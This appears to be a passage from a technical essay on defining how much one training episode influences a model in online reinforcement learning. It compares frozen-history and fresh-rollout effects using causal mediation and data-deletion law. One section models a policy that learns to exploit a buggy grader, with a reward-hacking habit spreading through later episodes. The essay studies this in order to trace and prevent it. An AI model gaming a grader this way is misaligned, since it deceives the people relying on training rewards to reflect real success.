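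Reusing the logged rollouts avoids generating new answers, which took 320 seconds per step in one setting, compared with 36 seconds for computing gradients. Zhu and colleagues use a separate ratio for each token because the product of these ratios over a whole answer varies too much. Their gradient therefore does not account for how the current policy changes the probability of reaching each point in an answer.

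They tested the approximation on 50 questions after 200 training steps. For 40 of the questions, the gradient from the old answers had a cosine similarity above 0.6 to the gradient from fresh answers. But when they used the gradients to find the most similar tenth of questions, the two versions agreed on only 28.8 per cent. They don't analyse the estimator's bias or variance. Questions that the base model always or never answered correctly provide no gradient, even if the current model could learn from them.

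The scores are still useful for selecting questions. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, CROPI reached 70.3 per cent accuracy on its target tests after 1,000 steps, compared with 69.4 per cent for training on all the questions and 68.0 per cent for training on a random tenth of them in each phase. Rege calls this kind of method an off-policy surrogate. CROPI scores questions instead of episodes, and it doesn't follow the effect of removing an episode through later updates or sampling.

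## Which questions the definition answers

A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots through its chemistry, but it also prevents pregnancies, which can cause clots too. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, uses this example to distinguish a direct effect from an indirect effect, which works by changing a third variable, the mediator. In online training, the cause is the learner's update on an episode, the outcome is the target function, and the later rollouts are the mediator.

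### Later rollouts as mediators

Suppose that a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which changes how well the drug works. To find a controlled direct effect, Pearl compares taking the drug with not taking it while fixing everyone's aspirin at the same dose. A frozen rerun makes the same kind of comparison. It changes whether the learner trains on the episode, and fixes the later rollouts at the logged continuation $c$:

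$$\Delta_k = G_0(c) - G_1(c)$$

As before, $G_0$ and $G_1$ are the final values of the target function without and with the episode's update.

For the natural direct effect, nobody prescribes a dose. Each patient takes the drug together with the amount of aspirin that they would have taken without it. In online training, the reference condition is the original run and the change is the removal of the episode, so each possible run keeps the rollouts that the original learner generated:

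$$\text{NDE} = \sum_c Q_1(c)\,\big[G_0(c)-G_1(c)\big]$$

This is the average frozen-history effect. Pearl describes the general formula as a weighted average of controlled direct effects. For the actual run, the natural and controlled direct effects are equal, because the log records the rollouts that occurred without intervention.

To find the indirect effect of removal, we keep the episode's update but replace the later rollouts with those that the altered learner would have generated. In the two-round bandit with the sign reversal, the effects are:

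| Effect of removing the first episode | Value |
|---|---|
| Total (fresh-rollout effect) | −0.223 |
| Natural direct (average frozen-history effect) | +0.012 |
| Natural indirect | −0.221 |

Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but this model isn't linear, so they add up to −0.209 instead of −0.223. Pearl's general rule is that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of reversing it. Restoring the episode has an indirect effect of +0.235, so the total effect is 0.012 − 0.235 = −0.223. Averaging the frozen-history effect over the altered learner's logs instead gives −0.002, so even the sign of the average direct effect can depend on which learner generated the logs.

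Natural effects are controversial in medicine because they are hard to measure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends time both on and off the drug, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. This is because the comparison combines a patient's response to the drug with the aspirin intake the same patient would have had without it. Naimi (2014) reviews the dispute over such "cross-world" counterfactuals. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) argues that a natural direct effect is empirically meaningful only if it is clear how someone could carry out the intervention.

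A training run meets this requirement. An operator can save the original learner's rollouts, restore an earlier checkpoint and train the altered learner on those rollouts, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to their exact state before treatment.

### Replaying a log and letting a system run

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain when replaying stored data gives the right answer. One can find out how a different image classifier would have performed by running it on the stored images and comparing its output with the stored labels. This works because every step between the changed classifier and the measured error is known. Replay fails for the system that places advertisements next to Bing's search results, because the stored clicks are responses to the advertisements the old system showed, and nobody knows how the same users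 would have responded to different ones.

For the direct effect, a frozen rerun is like the classifier, because the operator has the code for every update between the episode and the final model. The indirect effect also depends on how the environment would have responded to actions that aren't in the log.

Bottou and colleagues nevertheless defend asking what a change would do while assuming that some of its consequences don't occur. They ask how the Bing system would have performed with a different setting "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", although a real change would have provoked some. They call this an isolation assumption, warn that it holds only up to a point, and recommend tracking other measures, such as ad relevance, that might reveal when it fails.

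They also tested such an answer by using data from 22 million results pages to estimate what would happen if the system lowered the minimum score for prominent advertisements. The estimates closely matched measurements from a separate group of pages with a minimum about 18 per cent lower. The experiment assigned individual page views to groups regardless of user, so one person could see pages from both groups, and any lasting annoyance would have affected both. The test therefore supports the answer to the isolated question, but not a prediction of how users would eventually react. Similarly, a close match between an influence estimate and a frozen rerun supports only the estimate of the direct effect.

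### Is it "the influence" of an episode?

Papers often speak of an episode's influence without saying which effect they mean. The case for giving that name to the frozen-history effect has four premises:

1. The question concerns a particular model, so the answer should concern the run that produced it.
2. The log records the later episodes of that run. Drawing new ones brings in runs that never happened.
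3. Two people with the same log should get the same answer, without needing access to the environment.
4. An episode changes the model only through its gradient, so its influence is what that gradient taught.

Premise 1 doesn't favour either definition, because the fresh-rollout effect also starts from a particular run's log. Premise 2 overstates the difference, because a frozen rerun is also counterfactual, with updates that differ from the original ones as soon as the episode is removed. Premise 3 describes a practical benefit, but a repeatable measurement can still measure the wrong quantity. Premise 3 also holds only after both people have agreed on details such as whether to recompute advantages.

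Premise 4 is the most persuasive, but it supports the other side equally well. The episode's gradient changed the policy, and the changed policy generated different data, so the indirect effect also comes from the gradient. Freezing the log also doesn't isolate the gradient from what came later. In the bandit, the first episode's effect depends on which second episode the log contains. A defender can still make the narrower claim that the frozen-history effect measures what the gradient contributed alongside the other updates that built this model. That claim is correct, and it is enough for someone trying to explain the model's parameters.

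The case against the name also has four premises:

1. To say that an episode influenced a model implies that the model would have been different if the learner had not trained on it.
2. In that case, the policy would have generated its later episodes with different probabilities.
3. A frozen rerun uses the old episodes anyway, so it describes a history that the altered policy might never have produced.
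4. Causing later data is part of what an episode does, and a frozen rerun gives no credit for it.

Legal and technical work on deleting personal data offers a good reply to premise 3. In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) imagine that Alice posts on a public bulletin board, Bob copies her posts, and Alice then asks the operator to delete her data. Their standard compares the operator's records with those from a world without Alice in which everyone else sends exactly the same messages. In that world, Bob reposts messages that Alice never wrote. Cohen and colleagues accept this impossible history because their standard covers what the operator keeps, not what Bob does. An implausible comparison can therefore be the right one if there is a reason to hold the implausible part fixed.

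A defender can object to premise 4 that later episodes have their own frozen-history effects, so crediting an earlier episode with them would count the same learning twice. This would matter if influence scores had to add up to a total, but leave-one-out effects generally don't, even on a fixed dataset, and two causes can each be necessary for the same outcome.

Pearl gives an example of a direct effect from a hiring discrimination case. A US court defined the central question as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". That question suited the case, which concerned the employer's decision and not how race had affected the applicant's education, but the answer doesn't capture the whole effect of race on that person's career. The frozen-history effect likewise answers a legitimate question, but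 "direct influence" is a better name for it than "influence". Someone told that an episode "had no influence" on a model's cheating would reasonably conclude that the episode made no difference, which could be false.

### An episode that discovers an exploit

Suppose the program grading a model's answers has a bug, and one episode earns a high reward by exploiting it. The log also contains 499 later episodes that repeat the exploit. Rerunning training on the same log without the first episode still trains the model on all 499 later ones.

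Removing one of many episodes that use the exploit can change the final policy very little. Suppose the policy's probability $p$ of using the exploit starts at 0.001, and each episode that uses it adds $0.1\,(1-p)$ to the log-odds. This is the plain policy-gradient update with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 0.1. If no other episodes affect $p$, 500 episodes that use the exploit raise it to about 0.975. Rerunning training without one of them lowers the final value by only 0.00006.

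With fresh rollouts, the altered policy might never find the exploit, but it could also find it independently. If it does so once in 1,000 episodes, its chance of finding it in the next 2,000 is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} \approx 0.86$$

To measure the discovery's effect, we have to compare this with the original learner's chance of finding the exploit again, because a single update may not have raised that chance much. The table assumes that the chance per episode stays constant until the next find.

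| Chance per episode, untaught policy | Chance per episode after the discovery | Later episodes | Untaught policy finds it | Original learner finds it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 86% | 89% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | 86% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 86% |

The first row corresponds to the simple policy above, in which one update raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000. Removing the discovery then lowers the chance of a later discovery by less than three percentage points. A similar chain would probably have started without the first episode, even though 499 repetitions followed it. The discovery matters much more if the exploit is very rare or training is almost over.

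The untaught policy may also find the exploit too late to form the habit. If the habit takes 500 further episodes to form, the policy has to find the exploit within the first 1,500, which has a probability of 78 per cent.

For a log with 499 repetitions of the exploit, the frozen-history effect is close to zero whether the untaught policy finds the exploit once in 1,000 episodes or once in 100,000, because the rerun trains on the logged repetitions either way. This is the correct direct effect, but it doesn't show whether the model would have learned to cheat without the discovery.

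### Three more hard cases

An episode can stop exploration. Suppose a robot takes a risky route and falls, and its chance of choosing that route again drops from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent. There is then a 61 per cent chance that the log of the next 500 episodes contains no further attempts. If it contains none, a frozen rerun without the fall starts with a robot more willing to take the route, but gives it no data from which to learn whether the route is any good. With fresh rollouts, the robot would almost certainly try the route again and might find that it is usually faster.

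Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated and benefits from the treatment only when taking aspirin. The treatment helps this patient but has no natural direct effect on them. Removing the robot's fall may likewise help only because the robot then collects different data. We can't tell from the log whether removing the fall would help, because the log would look the same whether the route was excellent or useless.

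If two episodes in the same buffer discover the same exploit, the policy can still learn it from one when the other is removed. Each episode may therefore have little effect, even though removing both would matter. Frozen-history and fresh-rollout effects share this problem because both are measured by removing one episode at a time. In the simple policy above, the 500 separate frozen-history effects add up to about −0.03, whereas removing all 500 episodes together lowers the final probability by 0.97.

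Rerunning training on the logged rollouts and rerunning it with fresh rollouts give different answers when two duplicate episodes come from different rounds and the earlier one caused the later one. The rerun on logged rollouts keeps the later episode when the earlier one is removed, so the earlier one appears redundant. With fresh rollouts, the later episode may disappear too.

When all the answers in a GRPO group have the same reward, each has zero gradient and doesn't change the model. Setting one answer's weight to 0 then has no effect under either definition, as long as the rest of the update stays the same.

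That condition can fail for an answer whose advantage is zero because its reward is average. Suppose three answers have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages, divided by the standard deviation, are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If we remove the middle answer and recompute, the other two have advantages of +1 and −1. The middle answer had no gradient, but including it made the other two updates 22 per cent larger.

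A zero-gradient episode can also affect later data without changing the model. For example, a curriculum might move to harder questions once 80 per cent of logged answers are right, and a right answer counts towards that threshold even if its advantage is zero. Both of Rege's definitions miss this because setting an episode's weight to 0 stops the learner from training on it but leaves it in the record. To find out what would have happened if the episode had never occurred, we would have to delete it from the record as well, and the model might then receive different questions.

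### Matching the definition to the question

These cases suggest the following choices:

| Question | Later rollouts | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| What would we get by deleting this record from the log and retraining? | As logged | Frozen-history effect |
| Which updates built this behaviour? | As logged | Frozen-history effect, for groups as well as single episodes |
| Would the behaviour have arisen if the learner hadn't trained on this episode? | Generated again, over many runs | Fresh-rollout effect |
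| Does this training setup tend to produce the behaviour? | Generated again from the start of training | How often complete runs produce it |

The exploit case shows why groups of episodes matter for the question about updates. Scoring each episode separately would yield 500 negligible effects, while removing the whole group from the frozen log would reveal where the habit came from. Finding the right group is the hard part, and BehaviorTrace's tests suggest that current gradient scores are unreliable for that.

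The fourth question is usually more useful than the third to an operator who wants to prevent cheating, because removing the discovery leaves the bug in the grader, where the next policy can find it.

### Deleting data from a learner

When a learner doesn't collect its own data, the right standard for handling a deletion request is retraining on the frozen log without the deleted record. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Offline Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a learner that chooses the best lever from a stored list of pulls and rewards. After a deletion, its choice must be hard to distinguish from that of a learner that had only the remaining records. One of their methods subtracts the deleted records from stored totals and recomputes the choice, which is equivalent to retraining. Another adds random noise to obscure the deleted records' effect.

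*Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) applies a similar standard to data that arrive one item at a time. Its comparison run replaces each deleted item with a blank and keeps the rest of the sequence, much as a frozen rerun gives an episode weight 0 but keeps its step.

When the learner does collect its own data, Cohen and colleagues' standard no longer matches a frozen rerun. They replay other people's messages to the operator but let the operator's own responses change. In online reinforcement learning, the rollouts are the operator's responses. Suppose one user's conversation taught a model a habit, which the model repeated in 499 later rollouts. Applying the standard would mean keeping the other users' prompts and regenerating the model's answers. A frozen rerun would remove the conversation but still train on the 499 rollouts that repeat the habit.

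In *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) explicitly require fresh rollouts. They treat each episode as an interaction with one user. After a deletion, the learner's output must have the same distribution as if a dummy user had taken the deleted user's place from the start. Later users remain, but they interact with the altered policy, so their episodes can change.

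Their method usually meets this standard without collecting new data. During training, it computes each policy from running totals of visits and rewards, to which it adds random noise. When a user asks for deletion, the method tests whether the recorded noisy totals can also serve as a valid sample from a run without that user. If they can, the later policies and episodes stay as they are. If not, training restarts from that point with new interactions. With $T$ episodes, the probability of a restart is at most about

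$$\rho\,\sqrt{2\log_2 T}$$

where $\rho$ limits how much one user can change the distribution of the learner's output. For $\rho = 0.01$ and a million episodes, this is about 6 per cent. A smaller $\rho$ makes restarts rarer but requires more noise, which slows learning. The method also covers only problems with a small, finite set of situations and actions, so it doesn't apply to language models. An operator who trained in the ordinary way has no such guarantee and would need live retraining to meet the same standard.

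Repeated deletions again raise the question of what to hold fixed, because each deletion changes the model that later deletion requests are judged against. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) proposes comparing each new model with a run that never contained the latest deleted item but carried out all the earlier deletions as they happened. This holds the earlier deletions fixed but does not specify whether to hold fixed the rollouts between them.
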